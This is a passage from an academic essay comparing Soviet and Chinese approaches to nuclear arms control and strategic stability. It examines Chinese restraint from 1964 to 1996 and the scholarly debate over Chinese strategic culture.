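In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles worldwide. Brezhnev and his next two successors refused, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, agreed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, and under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The nuclear balance did not change enough between 1983 and 1987 to explain why Gorbachev agreed. The Soviet leadership had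 changed, and so had its view of how much danger the United States posed. START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules.

Inspection is the clearest test of whether weakness explains Soviet secrecy, because Moscow had opposed it since the Baruch Plan. If weakness had been the whole reason, secrecy should have faded with parity in the early 1970s. But the SALT agreements relied on satellites, and Soviet leaders continued to refuse inspectors on their territory. Gorbachev gave way within two years of taking office. In 1986 his government let American scientists set up seismic stations near its main nuclear test site, in a project Cochran had initiated with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The INF Treaty then sent American inspectors to Soviet missile bases. Khrushchev may have been telling the truth about why he refused inspection in the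 1950s, but the refusal lasted some 15 years after that reason had gone, which suggests that the closed political system also sustained it.

Economic decline and American pressure also pushed Gorbachev towards arms cuts. Soviet growth had slowed, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a nationwide missile defence, threatened an expensive new competition. For a time Gorbachev refused to sign any arms agreement unless Reagan gave up the initiative. Evangelista credits Soviet scientists with helping to persuade him that cheap countermeasures could defeat such a defence, which allowed him to drop the condition in 1987. An older leadership facing the same economy might have cut spending elsewhere or waited. This cannot be tested, but three of Gorbachev's predecessors had faced a version of these pressures and had not cut arms.

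The two governments came closest to sharing the Western concept in June 1990, when George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev issued a joint statement on further negotiations to strengthen strategic stability. It called for reducing the incentive to strike first, for fewer warheads on each missile and for weapons that could survive an attack, and its reasoning resembled that of American theorists in the 1960s. By then Soviet power was failing. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that both governments used the concept to justify their own aims in the START negotiations, that the United States used it to tip the balance in its own favour, and that the American version prevailed over the Soviet one in the 1991 treaty. If so, the Soviet Union endorsed the Western concept most fully while it was losing ground, the opposite of what the power-asymmetry explanation predicts. Chinese officials who suspect that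 strategic stability is a tool of American advantage could cite this history.

Arms talks began in 1969 and limits on launchers followed in 1972, but it was 1985 before Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the sentence about nuclear war that the Shenzhen declaration repeats. The large changes in forces came after that. Limits on the size of arsenals did follow parity in launchers, and nothing in the record suggests that Moscow would have accepted them much earlier. There is much less evidence of a shared doctrine. Soviet leaders were convinced that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they probably never believed that their own vulnerability was desirable or permanent.

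The Soviet case therefore supports the power-asymmetry explanation of when a weaker power accepts arms limits, but offers little support for it as an explanation of differing ideas about stability. The Soviet Union also kept refusing limits after 1967, when the Americans already regarded its second strike as secure, and signed an agreement when its launchers matched the Americans'. If China behaves the same way, it may refuse a cap even after its arsenal is large enough to survive an attack.

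## China as a small nuclear power, 1964–1996

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, fifteen years after the Soviet Union. In the early years its diplomats rejected nuclear agreements on much the same grounds as Gromyko had in 1946. But the Soviet Union built weapons quickly until it caught up with the United States, whereas China kept its force small for three decades, and either superpower might have destroyed most of it in a first strike.

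### The test ban and the promise of 1964

In July 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all but underground nuclear tests, China was 15 months from its first test. It had already warned Moscow not to promise that China would forgo nuclear weapons. On 31 July, Beijing responded to the agreement by calling for the abolition of all nuclear weapons and for a conference of the world's heads of government to discuss it (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). It then asked other governments for their support in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963). On the day of its first test, the Chinese government (1964) called the treaty "a big fraud" that consolidated the monopoly of three nuclear powers.

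The Soviet Union had answered the Baruch Plan with the same charge and demand, but by 1963 it was one of the nuclear monopolists. That August, NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported a Soviet claim that making two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy.

The Chinese complaint had some merit, because the treaty's exemption for underground tests suited countries that had already learned a great deal from testing in the open air. In a debate recorded by the United Nations (1982), the Irish prime minister, Charles Haughey, counted about 500 nuclear tests up to 1963 and some 800 since then. A country that had tested nothing would have given up the most by signing, so China's weakness is enough to explain why it refused. China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, after it had conducted 45 tests.

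In the 1964 statement, China also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or in any circumstances. The Soviet Union had not made this promise when it was weak. Countries with weaker armies often threaten to use nuclear weapons first. The United States planned to do so if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, and Khrushchev's strategy in the early 1960s relied on first use to make up for the poor quality of Soviet infantry. China kept its promise even though it faced a much stronger Soviet army on its northern border from the mid-1960s.

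China gave up fairly little by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, because nobody could verify the promise and a country with a few dozen weapons had little to gain by firing them first at a country with thousands. Still, the promise appears to have shaped military planning. The People's Liberation Army's (PLA) first comprehensive book on strategy, published in 1987, described only one operation for China's nuclear forces, a counterstrike after an enemy nuclear attack.

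### "Paper tigers" and a few bombs

Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), found from speeches, memoirs and party documents that Mao and his successors took nuclear weapons seriously, even though Mao called them "paper tigers". In 1950, during the Korean War, Mao wrote that if the Americans used atomic bombs, China, having none, "can only allow it to strike". In 1956 he said that China could not do without the bomb if it didn't want to be bullied. Fravel and Medeiros think he called the weapons "paper tigers" partly to stop the Chinese public from being intimidated.

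Mao believed that nuclear weapons could not win wars. He concluded in 1945 that atomic bombs alone could not have forced Japan to surrender, and held that people, not weapons, decided wars. He therefore thought the bomb was useful only for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear blackmail, and that neither required many weapons. A few months after the first test, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China did not want too many bombs and that "to have a few is just fine". In 1967 he reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs nobody could bomb his cities, but the remark comes from Richard Nixon's memoirs and is at best second-hand.

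Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, said much the same. He told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop building weapons once it had the power to counterattack. In 1983 he told Canada's prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, they would "also suffer some retaliation".

Fravel and Medeiros call this idea assured retaliation, which they prefer to the more common label, minimum deterrence. It means that a small number of weapons can deter an attack if they would survive it and do enough damage in return. This is close to the American idea of a second-strike capability, but there is no evidence that Mao or Deng ever worked out how many weapons had to survive or how much damage would be enough, calculations on which American strategists spent years.

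### Three decades of a vulnerable force

In 1969 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 10,500. China had only about 75 as late as 1974, by the estimate that Fravel and Medeiros use, and at most 151 in 1985, about half as many as Britain or France. In the mid-1980s each superpower had more than fifty times as many warheads as China. Speakers at the United Nations in 1982 put the world total at 40,000 to 50,000, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

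China had about 150 nuclear warheads twenty-one years after its first test, whereas the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 twenty years after its own.

China's weapons were also easy to destroy. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves and had to roll them out, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel before launch. The DF-5, the first Chinese missile that could reach Washington or Moscow, entered service in the early 1980s, but China reportedly had only four of them in the early 1990s, in fixed silos. Chinese bombers sat in the open and could reach only Japan and the Russian Far East. China's one missile submarine, launched in 1985, made no deterrent patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s. The country had no early warning of a missile attack, and the radio links to its nuclear forces might not have survived one.

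By Schelling's reasoning, a small, vulnerable force like China's should tempt both sides to strike first in a crisis. The Soviet Union does seem to have been tempted, since it openly threatened China's nuclear facilities in the summer of 1969. But China apparently did not plan to fire early. A 2020 paper from the Carnegie Endowment reports that its leaders were thought to keep warheads apart from missiles in peacetime and to be willing to wait days or weeks before retaliating. They appear to have accepted that they might lose most of their weapons and to have relied on uncertainty about the size of their arsenal to protect the rest.

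### Why China did not race

The power-asymmetry explanation doesn't strictly require a weak country to try to catch up. But a country that fears being locked into second place should, by the same reasoning, want to leave it, as the Soviet Union clearly did.

Fravel and Medeiros attribute China's restraint mainly to its leaders' belief that a few nuclear weapons were enough. Military priorities were consistent with this belief. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, told colleagues that China should not compare its numbers with the enemy's. He said it should first make its missiles more likely to survive and quicker to prepare, and consider accuracy later.

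Their other explanation is organisational. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval that began in 1966, cut the authorised staff of the PLA's main research academy from 1,000 to 300. The Second Artillery, the branch that ran China's nuclear missiles, had no office for academic research until 1978 and first studied nuclear operations systematically in the mid-1980s. Secrecy was so strict that many of its officers could not tell their families what they did. Weapons scientists decided what to build, working from general remarks by Mao and Deng that nobody could question. The officers most likely to argue for more missiles, as the Soviet military could, had little say.

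Fravel and Medeiros use the period after 1990 to test whether a shortage of money or expertise was all that had held back China's nuclear forces. China became richer, its military budget rose, and the PLA rebuilt its research institutes and rewrote almost all of its doctrine for conventional war. Chinese strategists also debated "limited deterrence", a doctrine that would have required forces able to fight a nuclear war at several levels. Their superiors rejected it, and the arsenal kept growing slowly, which suggests that a shortage of money or expertise was not the only constraint.

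Fravel and Medeiros admit that their sources are scarce, and most of the quotations come from collections that party editors selected. They also draw too sharp a contrast with Soviet doctrine. They write that by the 1980s Soviet planners had come to think a nuclear war could be won, and cite the BDM interviews, but the National Security Archive's account of those interviews suggests the opposite. The evidence for a contrast between Chinese and Soviet forces is much stronger.

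Fravel and Medeiros argue against poverty as an alternative explanation for China's small arsenal. Huang Hua, China's foreign minister, told the United Nations in 1982 that the country had "neither the resources nor the need" to take part in an arms race. But they say that defence took between 14 and 26 per cent of government spending from 1967 to 1982, and that China had enough fissile material for a larger arsenal. China had also finished developing the DF-3 and DF-4 missiles, which could reach Soviet targets, and could have mass-produced them. It later said that it had developed a neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon suited to stopping Soviet tanks, and had chosen not to deploy it.

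These points show that China could have built more weapons, but not how many more. A quarter of a poor government's budget is not much money, and it also had to pay for a very large army. Poverty and technical limits probably explain why China did not build thousands of warheads. They also probably explain, at least in part, why its weapons were so exposed, because quiet submarines, solid-fuel missiles and warning radars are difficult to make. They are much less convincing as a reason for not making another hundred copies of a missile that already worked, so the small size of the arsenal looks like a choice.

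China's restraint may also have had another cause related to power. From the early 1970s the United States and China were both hostile to the Soviet Union, and neither superpower could attack China without considering how the other would respond. Mao said in 1970 that the major powers did not dare start a world war because they had nuclear weapons. A third country could shelter behind that stalemate at little cost. *China at the UN*, a CIA memorandum from June 1982, reported a related worry in Beijing that Washington might accommodate Moscow in new arms control agreements. This explanation is an inference about motives, but if it is correct, China's restraint depended on circumstances as well as beliefs. Deng said something similar in 1981: "We will have more if they have more."

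### Why "deterrence" was a taboo word

For most of this period China officially opposed nuclear deterrence even though it had a nuclear deterrent. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, combines characters for military force and intimidation. According to Fravel and Medeiros, Chinese officials therefore understood deterrence as the superpowers frightening others into submission. The word does not appear in Mao's selected military works, but Deng used it in 1975, when he told missile-industry officials that China needed "some deterrent force" if others had it. After an internal debate in the 1980s, officials could use the word among themselves, but the government kept publicly condemning nuclear deterrence until 1996.

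Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains the taboo in the South China Morning Post's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024). He first cites China's weakness and the superpowers' "nuclear blackmail", as when Dwight Eisenhower threatened in 1953 to use nuclear weapons if China would not negotiate an end to the Korean War. Jiang compares China's experience to that of unarmed people facing a tyrant who waves a stick at the entrance to their village and promises to deal with anyone who disobeys. He adds that the word's aggressive sense conflicted with China's claim to pursue peaceful development.

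Part of the problem is that Western theorists distinguish deterrence (persuading a rival not to act) from compellence (forcing it to act), while Chinese military institutes use *weishe* for both. When an American official tells Chinese counterparts that the United States needs to strengthen deterrence, some of them take this to mean a plan for coercion. Jiang thinks this encourages Beijing to prepare for the worst.

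His account partly supports the power-asymmetry explanation. A country that has faced nuclear threats has good reason to dislike the vocabulary of those who made them, and Kosygin's "misanthropy" outburst in 1967 suggests that Soviet leaders once felt something similar. But France, also far weaker than the superpower it feared, readily called its own force a deterrent. Weakness may have given the Chinese word its bad associations, and the word's meaning and the party's self-image may have preserved them. Jiang himself cites strategic culture to explain why Americans doubt China's no-first-use promise. In his view, China treats nuclear weapons as a political gesture, while the United States studies how to use them in war.

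Jiang says that the taboo also left China with little theory of its own after Western deterrence theory arrived in the 1980s, and that the field is still very small. Chinese specialists therefore adopted Western concepts of stability while their government was still condemning the idea those concepts rest on.

### The conditions of 1982

On 11 June 1982 Huang Hua presented China's terms for nuclear disarmament to a special session of the UN General Assembly. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment volume, describes them as China's first concrete package of disarmament proposals. The United States and the Soviet Union would first stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and would cut all types of weapons and delivery systems by 50 per cent. China and the other nuclear powers would then stop too, and all of them would reduce their arsenals on an agreed scale.

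Huang also gave a general reason for distrusting freezes. He said history showed that the side ahead in an arms race tries to freeze it, while the side behind tries to catch up. He was talking about the two superpowers, but his remark also sums up why a weak country refuses limits, and it describes Kosygin's position in 1967 fairly well.

The conditions do not fit that reasoning so neatly. If the superpowers had halved their combined stockpile of 40,000 to 50,000 warheads, they would still have had more than a hundred times as many as China, so Huang was not asking for the numerical parity that the Soviet Union had insisted on in its own negotiations. He might have been able to set such generous terms because he expected nobody to meet them. The CIA had predicted three days earlier that China would use the session to distinguish itself from the superpowers and win favour in the Third World,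 and a demand that only the superpowers could satisfy served that purpose.

Huang's statement on verification also differed from early Soviet practice. He said that disarmament agreements should include strict and effective international verification, with sanctions for violators. But under his timetable, inspectors would have gone to American and Soviet bases long before going to China, so Beijing gave up nothing at the time by accepting the principle.

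He put politics before weapons, as Kosygin had. His first principle was that disarmament could not be separated from international security and that no country should seek hegemony. He challenged the Soviet Union, without naming it, to show good faith by withdrawing from Afghanistan. China was therefore treating arms control as part of a larger political settlement more than forty years before Xi defined strategic stability in those terms. At the time, its leaders did not expect China to be any other power's equal.

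### Which refusals look Soviet

Culture is not needed to explain why China refused certain arms agreements in its first years as a nuclear power, because the Soviet Union had refused the same kinds early in the nuclear age. Both rejected limits that would have locked in a rival's lead, called such limits a monopoly, and asked for a general ban on nuclear weapons instead. Both also hid the size of their forces and raised political disputes when others wanted to discuss arms.

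China's handling of its own weapons is harder to explain by weakness. It did not join the arms race, it gave up the threat of first use, and it accepted a force that Soviet commanders would have considered reckless. The beliefs of Mao and Deng, which nobody in the system could challenge, explain these choices better. Those beliefs belonged to the two men and the organisations they controlled, not to a centuries-old tradition of strategic thought.

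The regime-insecurity explanation fits these decades least well. The Communist Party had rarely looked more threatened than between the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, but fear for its survival did not by itself produce a nuclear build-up. After the Gulf War in 1991, Jiang Zemin, the new party leader, said that China would keep a "necessary" deterrent while directing its defence spending to conventional forces. The party's desire for control may even have limited the arsenal, since Fravel and Medeiros suggest that China gave up the neutron bomb partly because its leaders did not want field commanders to have the authority to use it.

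China's small arsenal was therefore partly its leaders' choice, although they later cited it as a reason to stay out of arms control. Soviet leaders, by contrast, were always trying to close the gap with the United States, so the only question was when they would succeed. Anyone who expects China's attitude to change at parity also has to explain why its leaders would seek parity.

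## The explanation from strategic culture and its critics, 1977–2016

Many scholars have read China's small arsenal as a sign that its leaders think about force in their own way. Such a way of thinking is usually called strategic culture, a term from an American study of the Soviet Union.

### Snyder's idea and his warning about it

In the mid-1970s American planners wanted to give the president "limited nuclear options", so that he could fire a few weapons instead of thousands. They assumed that if deterrence failed, Moscow would also hold back and choose its targets to limit the damage. Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, doubted this. He argued that Soviet military thought had its own historical, institutional and political roots, and that American ideas of mutual restraint conflicted with deeply held Soviet beliefs. Moscow might prefer to limit the damage itself, for instance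 by destroying American missiles before launch, rather than rely on the enemy's cooperation.

Snyder objected that game theorists wrote about "generic strategists" with no nationality or preconceptions. He instead defined a strategic culture as the sum of the ideas, conditioned emotional responses and habitual behaviour that members of a national community learn by instruction or imitation (quoted in Echevarria 2013, *Strategic Culture*). He thought these had a "semipermanence" that put them on a different level from mere policy.

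Snyder attached three caveats. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, doctrine was only one of the influences on leaders in a crisis, and even deep beliefs might change slowly as technology or circumstances changed. The last caveat implies that a Chinese government with a secure second strike might come to accept the Western concept of stability, though perhaps a generation late.

The Soviet build-up after 1972 partly supports his argument. But the United States was improving its ability to destroy Soviet missiles in the same years, so a preference for limiting damage by one's own efforts was hardly unique to Moscow.

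During the 1980s other scholars looked for national styles of strategy in other countries. Snyder (1990) responded with a warning, *The Concept of Strategic Culture: Caveat Emptor* ("let the buyer beware"). According to Echevarria, Snyder complained that people were using strategic culture to predict what states would do and to justify particular defence policies. He had meant it as a check on models that treat all governments alike.

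Echevarria thinks the trouble started with Snyder. If strategic culture includes habitual behaviour, then it both describes what a country does and supposedly causes it. Later writers added geography, climate, myths, technology and political structure, until it was hard to say what would not count as strategic culture. Snyder also assumed that each nation's historical experience is unique, although Russia and the West influenced each other for centuries. Echevarria adds that researchers who look for cultural differences will find them.

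### Johnston's two Chinese cultures

Westerners commonly saw China as a civilisation that traditionally disliked war, preferred building walls to sending out armies, and admired generals who won without fighting. The American political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested that view in *Cultural Realism* (1995), still the most careful study of Chinese strategic culture.

He first decided what would count as evidence. In his scheme, a strategic culture must include answers to three questions: whether war is a normal part of human affairs or an aberration, whether an enemy's gain is always one's own loss, and whether force works. The answers should lead to a ranking of three strategies: attack, defence and accommodation. If the old texts ranked them inconsistently, there would be no single Chinese strategic culture.

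Johnston then coded the Seven Military Classics, which include Sun Tzu's *Art of War*. The Song dynasty made these ancient works the standard canon for military officials in the eleventh century. He broke the texts down into claims about cause and effect and noted which actions their authors expected to make the state more secure.

He found two sets of ideas. One, which he called Confucian-Mencian after the philosophers Confucius and Mencius, holds that a virtuous ruler can win over his enemies and should use force only as a last resort. He called the other "parabellum", from the Latin maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It holds that conflict is constant, that enemies are bent on harm, and that violence is the most reliable way to deal with them. The Confucian language served mainly to justify decisions, while the actual advice came from the parabellum set. That advice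 included a principle of flexibility, which was to attack when strong and, when weak, to defend or make concessions until the balance improved.

Johnston studied the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and its long struggle with the Mongols to find out whether anyone had acted on these ideas. He compared the memorials in which officials advised the emperor with what the dynasty did. The officials ranked strategies much as the classics did, and the Ming used force more readily when it was strong. The Yongle emperor led five campaigns into the steppe between 1410 and 1424. By the late sixteenth century a weaker court was relying on walls, and in 1571 it made peace with the Mongol leader Altan Khan, giving him a title and trading rights.

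Culture may not be needed to explain this behavior, because theorists of power politics expect every ruler to attack when strong and concede when weak. Johnston replied that the preferences had persisted through very different circumstances, which suggested that people learned them rather than simply deriving them from the balance of power. Yuan-Kang Wang, who studied the Song and Ming dynasties in *Harmony and War* (2011), agreed that Confucian culture had not restrained either dynasty, but explained their conduct by the balance of power alone. Chinese history cannot easily settle this dispute, because the two accounts predict the same campaigns.

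If Johnston is right, China and the United States are unlikely to converge on a concept of nuclear stability, for a reason most cultural accounts do not give. A leadership in the parabellum tradition would show restraint while weak and become more forceful as it grew stronger, so China would become less interested in a stable balance as it caught up with the United States.

Johnston looked for the nuclear version of this pattern in a 1995–96 article on "limited deterrence", based on Chinese-language military writing. According to James Johnson's summary in *Chinese Approaches to Nuclear Warfighting* (2019), Johnston argued that Chinese strategists had never really accepted minimum deterrence, the idea that a few surviving weapons aimed at cities are enough. Since the late 1980s they had been describing a force that China should acquire when conditions allowed. It would deter conventional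 as well as nuclear war and, if deterrence failed, let China control the escalation and make the enemy back down. This would require accurate missiles able to survive an attack and get through missile defences, shorter-range nuclear weapons for military targets, China's own missile defences, and early-warning satellites.

China had almost none of these in 1996, so the article described an aspiration, which the strategists' superiors rejected. James Johnson thinks the strategists' ideas later shaped China's modernisation, but he concedes that official publications continued to favour a "lean and effective" force, not the one the strategists had hoped for.

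Johnston's work therefore raises the question of whose views count as Chinese strategic culture. The officers he read wanted something close to Soviet or American war planning, but Mao and Deng, who made the decisions, wanted only a few weapons. For decades the officers' views did not set policy, and the leaders' views were quite unlike the culture that Johnston found in the classics.

### Gray's objection

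Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who had helped develop Snyder's idea in the 1980s, was one of Johnston's main targets. Johnston thought that Gray's generation had made strategic culture impossible to test by including behaviour in its definition. If a scholar infers from China's small arsenal that Chinese culture favours small arsenals, the scholar cannot then use that culture to explain why the arsenal is small. If the arsenal grows, the scholar can always say that another side of the culture now prevails. Johnston therefore defined ideas separately from behaviour, so that he could test whether ideas influenced behaviour and could find that they did not.

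Gray answered Johnston in 1999 with an article subtitled "The First Generation of Theory Strikes Back". He argued that culture is the context in which people act, not a separate cause acting on them from outside. In his account, strategists bring their upbringing and training to everything they do, and what they do becomes part of what the next generation learns. He compared Johnston's method to that of a doctor who thinks body and mind are entirely separable. On this view, Johnston's wish for a testable theory had led him to misdescribe his subject.

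Johnston held to his position in a reply the same year, arguing that he could separate ideas from behaviour for study without believing that they are separate in life. A concept of culture that already includes behaviour cannot be tested against that behaviour, so it cannot show whether culture matters.

Gray came to think that the quarrel over defining strategic culture was unimportant. In a 2006 paper, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives 6.1* (2026), he called the failure to agree on a definition "rather foolish", since scholars agreed on the subject's content and roughly on how it worked. He thought the question of whether to include behaviour mattered greatly to theorists but to hardly anyone else. He also warned that culture was in danger of becoming a philosopher's stone for policy, and that anything fashionable must later go out of fashion.

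Gray may well be right that an officer preparing for a posting in Beijing can ignore the dispute, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what China will do when its arsenal is larger. An account that fits any outcome gives no reason to expect one over another. Echevarria makes a similar point about culture as context. If the context explains people's behavior, it must partly determine that behavior, and one should then be able to say what it rules out.

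### Li Bin's account

The fullest Chinese case for a distinctive nuclear culture is *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, which Li Bin edited with Tong Zhao in 2016. Li is a physicist who joined China's delegation to the test ban negotiations in 1996. His introduction describes two explanations for China's unusual policy. The first is that Chinese leaders think like everyone else and had few weapons only because the country was poor, in which case a rich China will build as many as the United States and Russia. The second is that they think differently. Li and his co-authors favour the second, but he still treats military strength as one of the causes, writing that the disagreements with American experts are "not merely the result of differing security environments and levels of military strength".

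He begins with how each country's analysts define danger. American analysts look for threats, meaning enemies, and measure each by its capability and intent. Americans arguing for missile defence in East Asia have to show that North Korea has missiles that could do harm, that it might use them, and that interceptors would help. Chinese analysts look for "security challenges", meaning situations where China is vulnerable. A challenge may involve no enemy, may begin at home, and need not be military. China's 2008 defence white paper listed American arms sales to Taiwan as one challenge and the developed countries' lead in economics, science and military affairs as another.

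Li's example of how the two approaches conflict is the nuclear "bunker buster", a warhead for buried targets that the George W. Bush administration considered developing. American officials saw it as a small research project that was aimed at countries that might acquire nuclear weapons and had nothing to do with China. Chinese experts reacted strongly because they feared that a weapon designed for the battlefield would weaken the taboo on nuclear use, on which a country that has promised not to fire first especially depends. China's situation had got worse even though no American had threatened it.

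In Li's account, the most important challenge is technical lagging, in which another country has mastered a military technology and China has not. Li expects China to study any such technology until it understands the principles, whether or not it plans to build the weapon.

Li offers two cases. When Chinese leaders heard about the neutron bomb, they worried that it might be a new generation of nuclear weapon, as the hydrogen bomb had been after the atomic bomb. They had scientists develop the technology but then decided not to manufacture or deploy the weapon, a decision Li attributes to the promise of no first use. The second case began after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983. Chinese scholars feared a wave of discoveries in the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe that would leave China further behind, which Li calls a "science surprise". In 1986 the Chinese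 government launched the 863 Plan, a national programme of high-technology research that included following American work on missile defence.

In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, Li (2015) argues that Americans judge stability by the weapons a rival has deployed or plans to deploy, because only those can affect a decision to attack in a crisis. Chinese experts also count technologies that nobody has deployed, since a country that lacks them may look like an easy target. American missile defence therefore worries them for two reasons. It might stop China's retaliation, a concern that Americans readily understand and have discussed for decades. It might also lead to scientific breakthroughs that widen the technological gap, a worry that Li says has been missing from every US-China nuclear dialogue.

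Li also explains why Chinese experts do not separate deterrence from compellence. Americans distinguish the two by asking whether a threat aims to preserve the status quo or to change it. Li accepts that this test works for a surprise nuclear attack, but says it fails in conflicts that escalate gradually. For example, a country might seize a neighbour's territory with conventional forces, then threaten to use nuclear weapons if the neighbour tries to take it back. The threat looks like deterrence if considered alone, because the invader wants things to stay as they are, but in the whole sequence the invader is using nuclear weapons to force its victim to accept a conquest. The two are even harder to tell apart in long territorial disputes, where nobody can agree on who first changed the status quo.

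Li says Chinese experts tend to look at the whole sequence. When they denounce nuclear deterrence, they usually mean the policy of threatening first use in a conventional war. If nuclear weapons served only to respond to nuclear attacks, there would be little compellence to object to.

Li applies similar reasoning to the size of arsenals. He estimates that about 100 surviving weapons would be enough to deter a nuclear attack, and infers that the far larger American arsenal must have other purposes, such as winning a nuclear war or maintaining hegemony. China rejects those purposes and doesn't need to match the American arsenal. When Chinese officials promise never to join an arms race, they mean a contest for leadership, and do not rule out building more missiles if American defences threaten China's ability to retaliate.

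This prediction rules out China seeking numerical parity for its own sake, but it is loose, because any increase short of parity could count as a response to missile defence, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise. The volume's opening summary expresses less confidence than Li does that the old thinking will last. According to the summary, other countries' strategies increasingly influence China's, and current debates in China could lead it to deploy new kinds of weapons.

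### What the cultural accounts have trouble explaining

Johnston and Li describe nearly opposite Chinese strategic cultures. Johnston's treats enemies as implacable and force as the best answer to them when the balance of power allows. Li's sees danger in situations more than in enemies and considers a few weapons enough. Johnston coded ancient texts and Ming memorials, while Li drew on policy documents and his own experience of talks with Americans. Johnston could object that Li has reported the idealised language in which Chinese officials justify themselves, and Li could reply that a Ming minister's views on the Mongols tell us little about a missile force. If two well-informed scholars can find such different cultures in one country, an outsider cannot safely predict which will govern Chinese policy at parity.

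Johnston and Li do agree that Chinese strategists care greatly about relative strength. The texts Johnston studies advise rulers to wait until they are strong, and Li's colleagues fear falling behind. Both accounts therefore overlap considerably with the power-asymmetry explanation.

The fear of technical lagging is the clearest case in which the power and cultural explanations are hard to separate. Li traces the fear to 1839 and the First Opium War, when Western power was first used against China on a large scale. Xu Weidi, a senior colonel who wrote the volume's opening chapter, traces it to the whole "century of humiliation" from 1839 to 1949. In both accounts, Chinese leaders learned from China's weakness that backward countries get attacked. The fear might fade as China grows stronger, as the power explanation suggests, or survive as a habit in people who have never known a weak China,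 as the cultural explanation suggests. Evidence from before 2016 can't show which explanation is right, because China was still behind.

Other countries have held the same belief. In February 1931 Stalin told Soviet industrial managers that old Russia had been beaten continually because it was backward, and that the country had ten years to close a gap of fifty or a hundred. Strong countries can have the same fear. The United States founded the agency now called DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent technological surprise. American officials evidently do worry about technologies that nobody has deployed, but they rarely treat them as a subject for arms control.

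China's decision to hold back the neutron bomb also has several explanations. Fravel and Medeiros suspect a reluctance to arm field commanders with it. China also had less need for the weapon by 1988, when it tested its design, because relations with Moscow were improving. The United States had hesitated too, when Jimmy Carter put off production in 1978 after protests in Europe. Ordinary political reasons can therefore lead a government to learn how to build the weapon but hold it back.

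Li's point about deterrence has a Western precedent too. Schelling, who invented the word "compellence", wrote in 1966 that the difference between compellence and deterrence may disappear once an engagement has begun. Chinese experts may apply that idea more widely than Americans do, but they did not need a separate philosophy to reach it.

Another difficulty for the cultural explanation is how quickly Chinese specialists took up Western ideas, including strategic stability. They began to join international nuclear discussions only in the late 1970s. By 2015, Li reported, China had led the work on a joint nuclear glossary with the other nuclear powers. He also noted that many Chinese scholars and students had accepted the American way of analysing threats as the only logical one. Li answered that the Chinese approach still dominates policy research. This is probably true, but it again places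 the culture in certain offices.

The contributors to the 2016 volume disagree about where China's strategic culture comes from. Xu emphasises revolutionary war and Marxist dialectics. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general, traces no first use to traditional strategic culture and the customs of the PLA. Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer, explains Chinese secrecy partly by a philosophy of holism. Several contributors served in the institutions they describe, so they have knowledge that outsiders lack but also a reason to present official policy as the product of wisdom. Li adds that economic arguments often prevail over security ones in China, which helped keep the arsenal small. That may be a cultural preference, but it looks more like the priority of a poor country trying to grow, which would be weaker in a richer one.

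### A recent cultural account and a realist attack

Bawa, Pandey and Kochhar (2024) continue the argument in *Culture, Traditions, and Strategies*, a paper from an Indian army think tank. They describe a dual culture in which Confucian-Mencian and realpolitik strands interact, and argue that Chinese leaders come to prefer offensive action while sincerely calling it defensive. They also give a cultural reason for China's resistance to arms control, arguing that verifying treaties requires openness, while Chinese statecraft has prized secrecy and deception since Sun Tzu.

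The Soviet Union refused inspectors for forty years without Sun Tzu's influence, which weakens the argument about secrecy. Much of the rest illustrates Echevarria's complaint about stereotypes. The authors match China's nuclear behaviour to classical stratagems such as "trouble the water to catch the fish", and so find cunning in both its restraint and its missile tests. They interpret no first use as a ruse that they call the "Fool" strategy, but the maxim they cite for it comes from the Japanese samurai. They also ascribe China's ambiguity partly to the nature of the Chinese language. Elsewhere they say that China wants stronger forces before it bargains and that its leaders fear unrest at home, so they use all three explanations of Chinese resistance and give no way to tell how much of it culture explains.

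James Johnson, a structural realist, criticises several works, including the volume by Li and Zhao, for presenting Chinese thinking as too static and benign. He argues that technical and organisational obstacles had kept China from building the force described in Johnston's limited deterrence article, and that most of them had gone by 2019. China had more accurate missiles, including one that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and had made its missile troops a full military service. He concludes that, whatever its official doctrine, China had already shifted in practice towards a posture for fighting a limited nuclear war.

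Some of his evidence is ambiguous. Mobile, solid-fuelled missiles and multiple warheads would help a country fight a limited war, but they would also help one that only wanted its retaliatory force to survive a first strike and get past missile defences. He admits in his conclusion that he is describing a trajectory, and does not claim that Beijing has adopted a war-fighting doctrine or will formally do so. His criticism of other scholars' methods is more persuasive. Scholars who relied on official statements and arms control specialists were likely to hear about restraint, because those specialists were the people who believed in it.

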